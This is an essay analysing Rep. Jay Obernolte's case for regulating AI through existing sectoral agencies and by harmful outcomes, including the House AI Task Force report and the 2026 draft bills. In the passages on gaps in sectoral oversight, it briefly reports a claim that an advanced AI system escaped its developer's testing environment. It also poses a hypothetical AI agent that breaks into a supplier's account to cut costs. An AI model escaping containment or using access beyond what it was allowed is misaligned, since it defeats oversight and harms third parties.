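# Jay Obernolte's case for regulating AI by sector and by harm

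## Obernolte's technical background and how he argues from it

Jay Obernolte is a Republican who has represented California's High Desert and Inland Empire in the US House of Representatives since 2021. He has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, founded a video game company, and leads House Republicans' work on AI. He thinks agencies that already oversee a field, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices, should also oversee AI in that field. He wants the law to target harmful results, not the design of the software, and he wants Congress to legislate in steps, through narrow bills that it revises as the technology changes.

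Obernolte says Congress can either take a broad approach and create a new agency for AI or give existing regulators more powers. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, at first favored the broad approach, telling the Washington Post in February 2023 that a "general agency" would work better than regulating AI separately in every use. Obernolte disagreed. He said in a May 2023 Post profile, which the Press Herald also ran, that handing the "entire issue to bureaucracy would be the wrong approach".

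Suppose a firm builds one image-recognition model and uses it in two products, a tool that looks for tumours in scans and a phone app that names garden plants. Under Obernolte's plan, the FDA would review the tumour tool and ask how often it misses a tumour and what happens to the patient when it does. No agency would review the plant app in advance, though ordinary consumer law would apply if the firm lied about it. Under a general agency, one AI office would oversee both products and could also impose duties on the underlying model before anyone knew how it would be used. In the strictest version, technology-wide licensing, the firm would need a government permit to build or release the model at all. The tumour tool might then face two regulators, unless Congress removed such tools from the FDA's authority.

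### Career

Obernolte took a degree in engineering and applied sciences at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1992, concentrating on computer science. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), he studied natural language processing (how machines handle written text) and computer vision. His master's degree dates from 1997, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025). He was working towards a doctorate when one of his video games sold well, and he left to run his company, FarSight Studios. The game was an American football title for the Sega Genesis, according to the Press Herald profile, but a tennis game according to Orange County Coast's *Rep. Jay Obernolte is driving the AI conversation in Congress* (2024), which also places the company's founding in a Caltech dorm room. Obernolte later earned a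 doctorate in public administration, with a dissertation on budget conflicts between the executive and the legislature.

Obernolte flew light aircraft, which led him into politics through a local airport board. He later became mayor of Big Bear Lake and a state assemblyman. In Congress he joined the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, which together handle much of the House's AI legislation. By January 2026 he was chairing the Research and Technology Subcommittee, according to UCR School of Public Policy's *Bridging Silicon Valley and Washington* (2026). In April 2026 House Republicans made him head of their Policy Committee, which helps set the party's legislative priorities. He is now the fourth-ranking Republican in the House, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile from the Revolving Door Project, which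 tracks corporate influence on government.

### The Task Force and its report

Obernolte had asked Kevin McCarthy, then Speaker of the House, for a working group on AI, but he got one only after Mike Johnson succeeded McCarthy. In February 2024 Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up the House AI Task Force, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes its purpose as spelling out the regulatory standards and acts of Congress that AI required. Its twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats held 25 hearings and roundtables over ten months.

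They delivered the report on December 17, 2024. It has 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, by its own count, which Iyer and Hendrix (2024) quote in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*. A summary by the law firm Steptoe gives 85 recommendations.

Steptoe also lists the seven general principles. Two of them summarize Obernolte's position: "Affirm the Use of a Sectoral Regulatory Structure" and "Take an Incremental Approach". A third is that legislators should identify what is new about an AI problem, since existing law may already cover the rest. The other four are to promote innovation, protect people against AI's risks and harms, equip the government with AI, and keep humans at the centre of policy.

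Several chapters apply the sectoral principle directly. The financial services chapter recommends that regulators build their own knowledge of AI, and that Congress consider "sandboxes" in which regulators can experiment with it. The healthcare chapter recommends standards for deciding who is liable when an AI system contributes to an injury. The members also addressed whether federal law should displace state AI laws, a question that later caused a bitter dispute, but they recommended only a study of the rules that already apply in each sector.

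Lieu had wanted a general agency in early 2023, but less than two years later the group he co-chaired endorsed existing regulators. That is decent but not overwhelming evidence that Obernolte's position had appeal outside his own party, since agreeing to a principle commits nobody to vote for a bill. The members called the report "not the final word on AI", according to Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024), and named antitrust, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and international cooperation among the subjects they had not fully explored. Obernolte called the report "a giant to-do list for future Congresses".

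### What the degree supports

Two short essays from 2023 show Obernolte's own reasoning better than what 24 members could agree on. He cites his credentials in both. In *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, an op-ed dated May 16, Obernolte (2023) says he is the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI and that he has written "millions of lines of code" as a programmer. The op-ed mainly proposes a single federal standard for personal data, arguing that regulation should start with data because data feeds the algorithms. The second essay, *The Role of Congress in Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in the June issue of The Ripon Forum (2023), the magazine of a Republican policy group. In it he mentions both degrees and the company, and says he is one of only four computer scientists in the House.

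The Ripon essay contains his most quoted technical claims. He writes that AI is "fundamentally still just software" and that AI systems "can still only do what we tell them to do". He argues that the real risks are deepfakes, government surveillance and foreign manipulation of public opinion, rather than "an army of robots with red laser eyes".

Obernolte is right that a chatbot is a program running on computers, with nothing more needed to explain it, and his training qualifies him to say so. But he also says that people should view AI no differently from the apps on their phones, and that does not follow. An autopilot is software too, and Obernolte, who is a pilot, would presumably not want aviation regulators to treat it like a phone app. How strictly the law should treat a program depends on what the program does and what happens when it fails. Obernolte takes this view himself in Nextgov's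 *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation* (2025), where he calls the risks of deployment "highly contextual".

The claim that computers do only what we tell them is much shakier. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program, but a neural network's behaviour comes out of training, for which developers write the procedure and choose the data. Obernolte knows this. The same essay describes algorithms that let computers "learn through experience", and in the January 2026 podcast from the UCR School of Public Policy he explains the difference between deterministic systems, which always return the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones, which may not. His sentence is true only in the sense that the processor executes its instructions. A regulator wants to know whether the system will do what its developer or user intended, and there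 the sentence was doubtful even in 2023. Another contributor to the same issue of The Ripon Forum warned that large generative models were outpacing people's ability to understand their strengths and limitations. By September 2026, members of both parties had bills aimed at the possibility that Obernolte's sentence rules out. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes one from Lieu and a Republican colleague that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models, and a Senate bill under which the Energy Department would test for loss of control.

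In his remarks about robots, Obernolte was responding to reporters and constituents who, by his account, kept asking what a future with AI would look like, many with the *Terminator* films in mind. But he dismisses the silliest version of the fear. In the serious version, a capable system pursues something its makers did not intend, which requires neither robots nor malice. His comparison of language models to parrots, in the Press Herald profile, has a similar weakness. He said that ChatGPT, like a parrot, does not understand its sentences. That may be true, but a system can do damage without understanding anything, as his own worries about cybercrime and privacy imply.

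His training helps most where he describes a specific mechanism. At a Ripon Society dinner, he said that AI's capacity to pierce digital privacy and "re-aggregate personal data" keeps him up at night, according to the Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. A computer scientist can judge this claim about what algorithms can do with scattered records, and it leads fairly directly to the privacy law he wanted. He also told the Post that nobody can write protective rules without first understanding the danger. This is a good argument for including people like him when rules are written, but it doesn't settle whether a congressional committee, the FDA or a new agency should be in charge.

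Much of the two essays concerns that separate matter. Obernolte credits America's lead in technology to a largely unregulated environment, which is a claim about economic history. He says that European privacy rules stifle innovation by focusing on mechanisms instead of outcomes, and that some European countries, which he doesn't name, have halted AI development altogether. In the op-ed, which ran in full in The Hill, he argues that handing AI to a new bureaucracy would cut out "the people's most direct voice in government", meaning Congress. Any of this might be right, but his technical training doesn't show whether it is. Lieu called Obernolte an expert and still preferred a general agency. He told the Post he was not sure they disagreed about the result: "The question is how we go about doing that."

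Obernolte's doctorate in public administration and his years in city and state government are relevant to questions about institutions, but neither essay mentions them. His suspicion of regulation seems to come at least as much from running a business. In the profile that Orange County Coast republished, he told the Orange County Register that his children could not build the kind of company in today's California that he built 30 years ago. One owner's experience is evidence of what rules cost small firms, but it is weaker evidence of what rules the largest AI developers could bear.

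### Colleagues, lobbyists and critics

Colleagues in both parties praise Obernolte's knowledge and his restraint in using it. Darrell Issa, a Republican on the Task Force, told Bloomberg Government that Obernolte did not "push his conclusions" and encouraged members to learn for themselves. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat, credited him with dropping the usual order of seniority and party in meetings. In 2023, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Post that Congress often legislates on things it does not understand, and that members then look to a colleague they trust, as senators once looked to the former astronaut Bill Nelson on space. Allen said Obernolte was trying to become that person on AI, but declined to say whether he had succeeded.

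Lobbyists praise him too. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Bloomberg Government that Obernolte would have a seat at the table on AI, "if not the head". Craig Albright of BSA, a software industry group, saw a great opportunity but added that Obernolte would still have to convince others in leadership. Their work depends on access to members like him, so their praise is weak evidence of anything except that industry finds him easy to deal with.

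The Revolving Door Project thinks industry finds him too easy to deal with. It points out that OpenAI, IBM and Scale AI praised the Task Force report, as did an advocacy group founded by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Citing the tracker Tech Influence Watch, it reports $259,682 from American Mission, the Republican branch of a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. US law bars super PACs from giving money directly to candidates, so this is presumably spending on his behalf. It counts another $32,134 in donations from employees of Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Palantir, Microsoft and Meta.

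FarSight looks like a minor conflict of interest at most. It makes small-budget games, many based on sports such as bowling and cornhole, and Obernolte stepped back from daily management in 2013. The political money deserves more attention, but it cannot be the source of his views, because he had published them by 2023 and the Revolving Door Project reports the money in connection with his 2026 primary. AI investors probably support him because they like what he already believed. Their support is no reason to think his arguments are wrong, but it is a reason to judge those arguments on their merits instead of deferring to his expertise, particularly on questions that are outside that expertise and in which his backers have a stake.

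### Whether he has changed his mind

Obernolte was still using the line about red laser eyes in November 2024, in WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), where he listed the serious issues as disinformation, national security, breaches of privacy and cyber fraud. His vocabulary had changed by July 2026, when he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which puts duties on the developers of the most powerful models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes his statement that the bill "will protect Americans from catastrophic risk".

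This is a change of emphasis. Neither 2023 essay proposes any special duty for the developers of the strongest models, and a legislator who thought of those models as phone apps would have no reason to single them out. It is harder to tell how far his beliefs have moved. The statement contains no retraction, and "catastrophic risk" could refer to cyberattacks rather than a machine that escapes control, so someone who has always worried about cyberattacks could use the phrase without changing their views.

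His party's leaders have stayed closer to his 2023 position. In September 2026, after AI companies warned publicly about the dangers of their most advanced models, Speaker Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that the companies could regulate themselves, while President Trump called the issue a "hoax", as Roll Call reported. Lieu thinks Obernolte has not moved far enough. When Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released an earlier draft of their legislation in June, Lieu and two fellow Democrats replied that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026).

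## Why he wants existing regulators rather than a new agency or licence

Obernolte's case for existing regulators has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The risk of an AI system depends on what people use it for.
2. The agencies that oversee a field already know the uses in that field.
3. Teaching those agencies about AI is easier than teaching an AI agency about every field.
4. So Congress should equip the existing agencies to regulate AI, instead of creating a new agency or making developers get a licence.

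He set all of this out in *A balanced vision for regulating AI*, an August 2025 Siemens USA podcast interview with Barbara Humpton, who headed the company. He said it would be a lot easier to teach the FDA what it does not yet know about AI than to teach a new body what the FDA has learned over decades of protecting patients.

### The pacemaker and the video game

Obernolte usually explains the point about use with an example of one model in two products. According to MeriTalk, he said at an industry summit in February 2026 that a model could be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker and harmless in a video game: "Same model, two different deployments, completely different risk profiles."

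He did not say what the model would do, but it might learn the normal rhythm of a signal and react when the rhythm changes. Suppose it gets one reading in ten thousand wrong. In the game, it follows the player's button presses and makes the next level easier when the player struggles, so a mistake makes the level slightly too hard. In the pacemaker, it follows the heart, which beats about 100,000 times a day. The same error rate means about ten mistakes a day, any of which could withhold a pulse that the patient needs. A single limit on the error rate would either ban the game or allow a pacemaker that could kill the patient.

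This is a good argument against a rule that treats every AI system alike. But the model in the example can do only one thing, so all the danger comes from what its maker connects it to. A large language model still has its other abilities when it is used for a single task. If the game's designers use one to voice the villain, a player may be able to get the villain to explain how to write malicious software, and the game setting does little to reduce that danger.

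### What NIST wrote about context

Nextgov reported that in April 2025 Obernolte cited the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, when he called the risks of deployment "highly contextual." But NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, uses that phrase to describe how much risk people will accept, not how much risk there is.

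His reading is still fair. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and both depend on how the system is used. It also warns that laboratory measurements may not match what happens in the real world, and tells organizations to follow their own sector's risk criteria where these exist.

Other passages support his case less well. NIST writes that some risks may be latent early in a system's life and grow as the system adapts. It also writes that a company using somebody else's pre-trained model may not realize that its own use carries risks the developer did not foresee, and that developers and users share responsibility. It describes the framework as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". So NIST supports the claim that risk depends on use, but not the stronger claim that it depends only on use. The case against any regulator for the model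 itself relies on something close to the stronger claim, because somebody has to monitor the model if part of the risk comes with it.

### How hub and spoke would work

Whitford (2026), in *US Representative Obernolte calls for ‘hub and spoke’ AI legislation*, reported that Obernolte calls his plan "hub and spoke" and contrasts it with the European Union's "centralized" approach. The spokes are the sectoral regulators, and the hub is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing and standards body inside NIST. The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

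The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have CAISI, the hub, catalogue the tests that companies and academics already use, check whether they work, and produce resources that agencies can use to evaluate AI for their own purposes. CAISI would also meet agencies and companies twice a year to share methods and speed up standards for fields such as agriculture and health care. Obernolte also wants all sectoral regulators to have sandboxes like those the Task Force suggested for finance, and pools of technical experts that any agency can draw on.

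Each agency then uses these tools under the legal powers it already has. The FDA can keep a medical device off the market. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can investigate and sue employers who discriminate. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect workplaces and fine employers. Fisher Phillips' *Regulate AI Outcomes, Not AI Tools* (2025) reports that Obernolte used all three as examples at a law firm's conference. In his examples, the EEOC would assess hiring tools and OSHA would assess systems that monitor factory workers.

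For a program that ranks résumés, CAISI might publish a test in which an examiner submits pairs of résumés that differ only in a detail suggesting the applicant's race, and measures the gap in their rankings. The EEOC could then use this test instead of having to invent one. It would decide how large a gap counts as discrimination and which employers to investigate, so CAISI would not have to interpret employment law.

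The hub fixes a weakness in the third premise. Even if it is easier to teach the FDA about AI than to teach a new agency about medicine, there are dozens of agencies to teach, and without a shared source of expertise each would have to "reinvent the wheel", as Obernolte said. Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy officer, proposed nearly the same arrangement in 2023. In The Hill's *Why a single AI regulator just won’t work*, Montgomery argued that the Federal Railroad Administration knows railroads thoroughly and an AI agency would know nothing about them, and suggested a central body that would advise agencies but not regulate. IBM sells AI and had an interest in avoiding a new regulator. Zoe Lofgren, a senior California Democrat with no such stake, reached a similar view, saying in Government Executive's *No new agency needed for AI regulation* that no agency can be an expert in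 everything.

All three picture an agency that takes over from the FDA and other existing regulators. An AI agency could instead work alongside them. It would then need to understand AI models, which is already CAISI's job, but not medicine or railroads. Obernolte's real disagreement with people who want an AI agency is over whether a central body should have the power to order or forbid anything.

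Obernolte knows that the European Union kept its sectoral regulators and added to them. In the Humpton interview, he objects that firms there will need another licence for everything except the lowest-risk uses. This overstates what the law the EU adopted in 2024 requires. Makers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance, and makers of medical devices use the bodies that already certify such devices.

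His argument is stronger when he says that nobody agrees what AI is, since an AI agency would need a definition to know what it regulates. He told Humpton that federal statute contains no definition, but a 2020 act has one, and his own draft would amend it. Still, his personal definition, a machine that seems human when you interact with it, supports his argument because it leaves out the pacemaker.

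### His case against permits

Obernolte made a different argument in 2023, shortly after Elon Musk and other technologists published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The European Parliament was then considering permits for AI developers. Obernolte told Fox News that copying the idea would accomplish nothing, because lawmakers had not worked out which harms they wanted to prevent. He argued that a permit system would only move that question from Congress to the executive branch, and asked why a bureaucracy would think more clearly about dangers that were so "theoretical and poorly defined".

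It was reasonable to ask this at the time, because an official who grants or refuses permits needs a test to apply. Congress gave the FDA one by telling it to judge whether devices are safe and effective, but an AI office in 2023 would have had nothing similar. This is an argument for waiting, though, and it gets weaker as Congress decides what the test should be. Obernolte's 2026 draft defines catastrophic risk by the number of people a model might kill or injure, the value of the property it might destroy, and the ways it might do so. With that definition, Congress could now tell the official what to look for.

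Obernolte objects to requiring a permit for AI technology before anybody has chosen a use for it. He does not object to permits in general, and he cites one kind, the FDA's authorization of medical devices, as a success.

### The case for a new agency

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wanted safety reviews before wide release, much like the FDA's. Montgomery, who testified at the same hearing, disagreed with them.

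The best reason for a licence is that sectoral regulators get involved late, when a product enters their field. By then the developer has finished the model, and may have sold access to thousands of companies or published it for anyone to download. If the model can help with a cyberattack, every product that uses it may be able to as well, yet no agency is responsible for the developer, the one company that could fix the problem at its source. A licensing agency would have to decide while it could still refuse, and a developer that might lose its licence has a reason to look for problems. A single agency would also find it easier to spot a fault that shows up in several fields, such as a model that misreads both medical notes and loan applications.

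Altman's company might have gained from a licence that kept smaller rivals out. Obernolte told Humpton that he already worries that only the biggest companies will be able to afford to build the strongest models, and a costly licence would make that worse. This concern is a reason to limit the licence to the largest developers, but it doesn't address the point about timing.

### Chatbots and other gaps

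Obernolte acknowledges that some AI systems are hard to assess. He told Humpton that industrial AI is easy to assess because its surroundings limit what can go wrong. For example, robot arms build a widget behind caution tape, and someone checks the widget. With a chatbot, he said, "you have no idea about risks". It might help someone build a biological weapon, encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts, or show racial bias.

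He did not say which agencies should deal with these three dangers, and the answer isn't obvious. The EEOC can act on bias if an employer uses the chatbot to sort job applicants, but not if a student uses it to study history. The FDA could review a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, but a teenager in distress may confide in one sold as a general assistant. No sector regulator is responsible for advice on biological weapons. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, comes closest to covering the whole product, but it mostly acts after the harm has happened.

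When an agency's authority depends on how a product is used, companies also have a reason to be careful about how they describe that use. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, recalled in Fierce Healthcare's *Deputy Secretary O’Neill talks radical transformation of government and AI* that makers of health apps would first sell them as consumer devices and avoid making health claims, then seek FDA clearance once they had more money. His complaint was that approvals were slow and expensive, which is fair. But his account also shows how a product can reach patients before the agency with expertise in patients has reviewed it.

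Other risks arise before an AI system is put to any use. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, gave an example in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), saying that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. A model under test has no patients, passengers or job applicants, so no sectoral regulator has a reason to be watching it. Obernolte's response is the FRONTIER Act, which Houchin was helping to introduce and which applies however a model is used. This is sensible, but by proposing it he concedes that the context of use does not capture all the risk.

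### Whether the agencies are ready

Obernolte's favourite evidence that sectoral regulators can cope is the FDA's record. In August 2025 he said it had processed over a thousand applications for AI in medical devices, and by February 2026 he was saying it had issued "thousands of permits". The first figure is right, since HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today* put the number of approved AI devices at more than 1,200 in about September 2025. The second is not believable, because the FDA would have had to approve up to 800 more devices in five months just to reach two thousand. Still, handling over a thousand applications has given the FDA experience that no new agency would start with.

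The number of approvals does not show how well the FDA reviews AI, though. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) explains that the agency designed its procedures for devices that stay the same after approval, whereas developers keep updating AI. Ami Bera, a California Democrat and doctor who served on the House AI Task Force, said at a February 2025 event with Obernolte that what the FDA approves today could be "totally different a year from now" (Franklin Center, *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force*, 2025). Bera also asked whether an algorithm that a hospital had tested on patients in San Francisco would work in a small rural hospital in Alabama. An executive at Viz.ai, which makes medical AI, told Congress that the FDA was not really designed to evaluate the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Urged to Update FDA Authorities to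 Keep Up With AI* (2025). Unlike Bera, Viz.ai has an interest in changing the process because it needs FDA approval.

The EEOC is a harder case for Obernolte. Congress never gave it the power to write binding rules on what counts as discrimination under the main employment discrimination statute, so it relies on guidance and lawsuits. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice disadvantages one group without any intent to discriminate. A résumé program that learns bias from past hiring decisions is a clear example. Obernolte used the same example at Georgetown University in February 2025, according to The Hoya's *Congressman Calls for Nonpartisan Approach to AI Policy*, as a case that needs specialized AI legislation because automated hiring decisions affect people's lives so much. CAISI could give the EEOC an excellent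 test for such bias, but the EEOC could choose not to use it. OSHA has no specific standard for software that monitors workers. It would have to rely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized serious hazards, which is poorly suited to, say, an algorithm that sets an exhausting pace.

CAISI's funding and legal mandate are uncertain. The White House asked Congress to cut the budget of NIST, which houses CAISI, by $325 million for fiscal 2026. Mollenkamp's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* reported in January 2026 that the compromise spending bill rejected the cut. Obernolte wants to protect CAISI by writing it into law. At a hearing that month, he said it is unhealthy for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", and MeriTalk reported that he wanted a long-term mission instead. Yet his draft would end CAISI's legal mandate after three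 years. It would authorize $100 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate, and CAISI would have to use the same money to oversee audits of the largest AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI calls this expanded role "quasi-regulatory" and notes that the draft would move CAISI out of NIST. The added work might leave CAISI less time to help the FDA and the EEOC.

Under one clause in the draft, no government body may use information that a company shares with CAISI to regulate the activity the information concerns. Companies will probably share more because of this, but it could directly weaken the link between hub and spokes. For example, if a developer told CAISI that its model gave dangerous medical advice, the FDA apparently could not use the disclosure against the developer's medical product.

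Obernolte acknowledges that the agencies are not ready. He said in 2024 that they would need trained staff, agreed standards, sandboxes and steady funding, and in 2025 that nobody can expect them all to be experts on AI. CAISI is a decent answer to the lack of expertise. A new agency, as Montgomery pointed out, would also have budget problems and would take years to set up. But the existing agencies lack more than expertise. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes many provisions on frontier models, workforce data and research, but no new powers over AI for the FDA, the EEOC or OSHA. That is a large omission from a plan to "empower" sectoral regulators.

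### Sara Jacobs's version

The day before Obernolte released his draft, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the Sectoral AI Governance Act, which would give agencies powers they now lack. An agency could write rules wherever the use of AI is likely to contribute materially to violations of a federal law it already enforces. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bill to Hold AI Accountable* (2026) gives the example of a tenant-screening program that marks down applicants from mostly Black or Hispanic areas, even when their income and credit match those of successful applicants. The housing department could require landlords' software to pass a test for such patterns before anyone uses it.

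Jacobs starts from Obernolte's premise that the agencies which know a field should govern AI in it, and gives NIST a similar advisory role. But Jacobs would give the agencies authority to make rules, while Obernolte's draft would give them better tools. Jacobs would also require them to report every two years on how they had used that authority or why they had declined to. The reports would not force a reluctant EEOC to act, but they would make its reluctance public. Jacobs's bill does little about chatbots that fall outside any one agency's field, because it covers only conduct that some federal law already prohibits. It also would not help with a model that escapes during testing.

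Obernolte and Jacobs are closer on state regulation than one might expect from their parties. Obernolte's draft would place a three-year block on state laws aimed at AI model development but leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Jacobs would let states regulate automated decisions unless their rules conflict with the act or with federal agency rules issued under it. States could therefore lose authority under Jacobs's bill too, as agencies issue more rules.

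## Regulating outcomes, one step at a time

Obernolte also argues for outcome-based regulation, in which rules prohibit or penalize a harmful result instead of prescribing how developers design or build a system. He usually presents it together with sectoral regulation, which concerns who enforces a rule rather than what the rule targets.

Congress could regulate by sector without regulating outcomes, or the reverse. Suppose it wants to stop hiring software from discriminating. If it lets the EEOC sue employers whose software turns away qualified Black applicants, the rule is both sectoral and outcome-based. If it has the EEOC decide which data developers may use to train hiring software, the rule is still sectoral but governs design. If it creates the general AI agency that Obernolte opposes, and gives it only the power to fine companies whose systems discriminate, the rule is outcome-based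 but not sectoral.

The FDA, Obernolte's favourite example, regulates both outcomes and how companies develop products. It mainly judges whether a medical device is safe and effective, but it does so before anyone sells the device, and it also makes manufacturers follow set procedures for design and testing. Anyone who cites the FDA as a success therefore accepts some rules about how companies build their products.

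### Naming the harm first

Obernolte's argument starts from the view, which he gave to Fox News in 2023, that lawmakers must name the "bad outcomes" they fear before they write rules. He thought the open letter calling for a pause in AI development did not do this. The letter warned of machines that would automate all jobs, outsmart people and take control of civilization, but he said even the "deep thinkers" behind it did not know exactly what they feared.

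This complaint is slightly odd from someone who wants the law to target outcomes, because losing control of civilization is clearly an outcome. But the letter didn't explain how it would happen, and Obernolte was right that legislators needed something more specific, since a court could not enforce a ban on losing control of civilization. Academics also had difficulty being specific. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues found little consensus on which harms regulation should address or how.

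Obernolte says that once lawmakers have a list of harms, they will find that many are already illegal. His usual example is theft. The Hoya reported that he said at Georgetown in February 2025 that using AI to steal money is a crime and "we don't need to pass a law to do that". That July, according to Fisher Phillips, he said the same of hiring decisions based on race and called it a misconception that AI is largely unregulated. He accepts that AI gives criminals new methods and that the police need new tools to catch them. But he thinks the crimes don't need new definitions, and that new laws should fill the gaps in existing law.

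Deepfakes are one gap, and he admits they are hard to legislate on. He told WTOP that everyone might agree nobody should fake a politician's words, but that an opponent who generated a picture of Darth Vader with an arm around Obernolte would call it parody. He suggested asking whether a reasonable person would believe the picture was real. This is a good example of an outcome-based test because it depends on whether the picture deceives people, regardless of whether its maker used AI.

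### Europe's rules and Thierer's defence

Obernolte was referring to data privacy rules when he complained in The Ripon Forum that European rules focus on "mechanisms instead of on outcomes". The EU's AI Act did not become law until the following year. His description of the privacy rules is fair, because a company in the EU needs a legal ground for processing personal data, and usually has to keep records of the processing, even if nobody is harmed.

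But the American privacy bill Obernolte was backing at the time had a similar design. It would have let people find out what data companies collect about them and given them some control over its use, which also regulates the mechanism. This makes sense because if a dozen companies hold someone's details and a fraudster pieces together a profile, the victim will probably never learn which company was careless. Obernolte's worry about AI piercing digital privacy is therefore a reason to make an exception to his principle.

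Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took up Obernolte's phrase in the institute's *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation* in June 2023. He argued that rules on data and models treat a new algorithm as guilty until proven innocent. Inspectors would have to guess at worst cases, and every inspection would give somebody a chance to delay or veto the product. Under rules on outcomes, regulators would wait for evidence of harm and then address that specific harm. Thierer listed agencies that were already doing this, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which had just made Tesla recall more than 300,000 cars to update their self-driving software. Negligence and product liability law would cover much of the rest, and Congress could fill gaps later.

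Thierer's best point is against requiring developers to explain why a system does what it does, as many advocates of process rules want. Nobody can yet do this fully for a large neural network, so the requirement would ban such a system if it were strict and produce paperwork if it were loose. But the same opacity causes trouble for outcome-based rules, since a person who sues over a harmful decision may have to show what caused it.

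Thierer also conflates two kinds of rule. "Regulate performance, not process", a slogan Thierer borrows from another think tank, could mean that a product has to pass a test before sale, as at the FDA, or that its maker pays if somebody gets hurt. Thierer's talk of innocence until proven guilty fits only the second kind, which is also the target of most objections to outcome-based regulation.

### Screening résumés

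Obernolte's Georgetown example is a hard case for his principle. It concerned résumé-screening software, which he thinks needs its own legislation, and he said that such screening "deserves a lot of extra scrutiny". He did not name the company that had used the software, but the story fits Amazon, which abandoned an experimental tool after finding that it marked down women.

Biased hiring is already illegal, but such software might need its own law because its bias can go unnoticed. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and the software passes 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The pass rate is 20% for men and 12% for women, so women pass at 60% of the men's rate. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, anything below 80% suggests discrimination. But a woman whom the software turns down sees only her own rejection, and the employer may never have looked at the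 figures that would reveal the problem.

The law against the outcome therefore does little unless somebody has a duty to keep the figures and compare them, which is a rule about process. Obernolte did not say what his extra scrutiny would involve, but it is hard to think of a version that covers only results and imposes no duty on the companies that make or use the tool. The slogan "regulate outcomes, not tools" is thus too simple, but this does not refute him, since a duty to measure results is much lighter than a rule about how to build the software.

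Existing law offers some help here. Fisher Phillips points to a discrimination suit over the hiring tools of Workday, which sells software to other employers. A court has allowed the suit to proceed as a class action, which helps the lone applicant because lawyers can look for a pattern across many rejections. The suit also raises the question of whether Workday or the employers should be held responsible for any pattern they find.

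### Who answers for the harm

In September 2026 Obernolte said that it is unclear who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. This is a serious gap for someone who wants to regulate outcomes. A rule about design applies to a particular company, but a rule that penalizes a result also has to identify whom to penalize, and with AI there are often several candidates.

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant recommends a fatal dose of a drug. One company trained the underlying model, another adapted it for medicine, the hospital chose to install it, and a doctor accepted the recommendation. Each can plausibly blame the others. Courts have long experience of dividing blame and may eventually work out how to do it here. Until then, none of the four knows how much care the law expects, so the threat of a penalty gives them only a weak incentive to be careful. The Task Force saw this problem in health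 care and recommended liability standards there, but the problem is just as real in banking and transport.

The uncertainty also weakens the example of theft, which requires intent to steal. If a company tells an AI agent to cut its costs, and the agent finds a way into a supplier's account and moves the money, perhaps no person intended a theft. The supplier could still sue to get the money back, but there might be nobody to convict under the criminal law that Obernolte relies on. By his own method, Congress should fill this kind of gap, and it ought to be a high priority because every other outcome-based rule depends on knowing whom to penalize.

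### Harms that are irreversible or hard to trace

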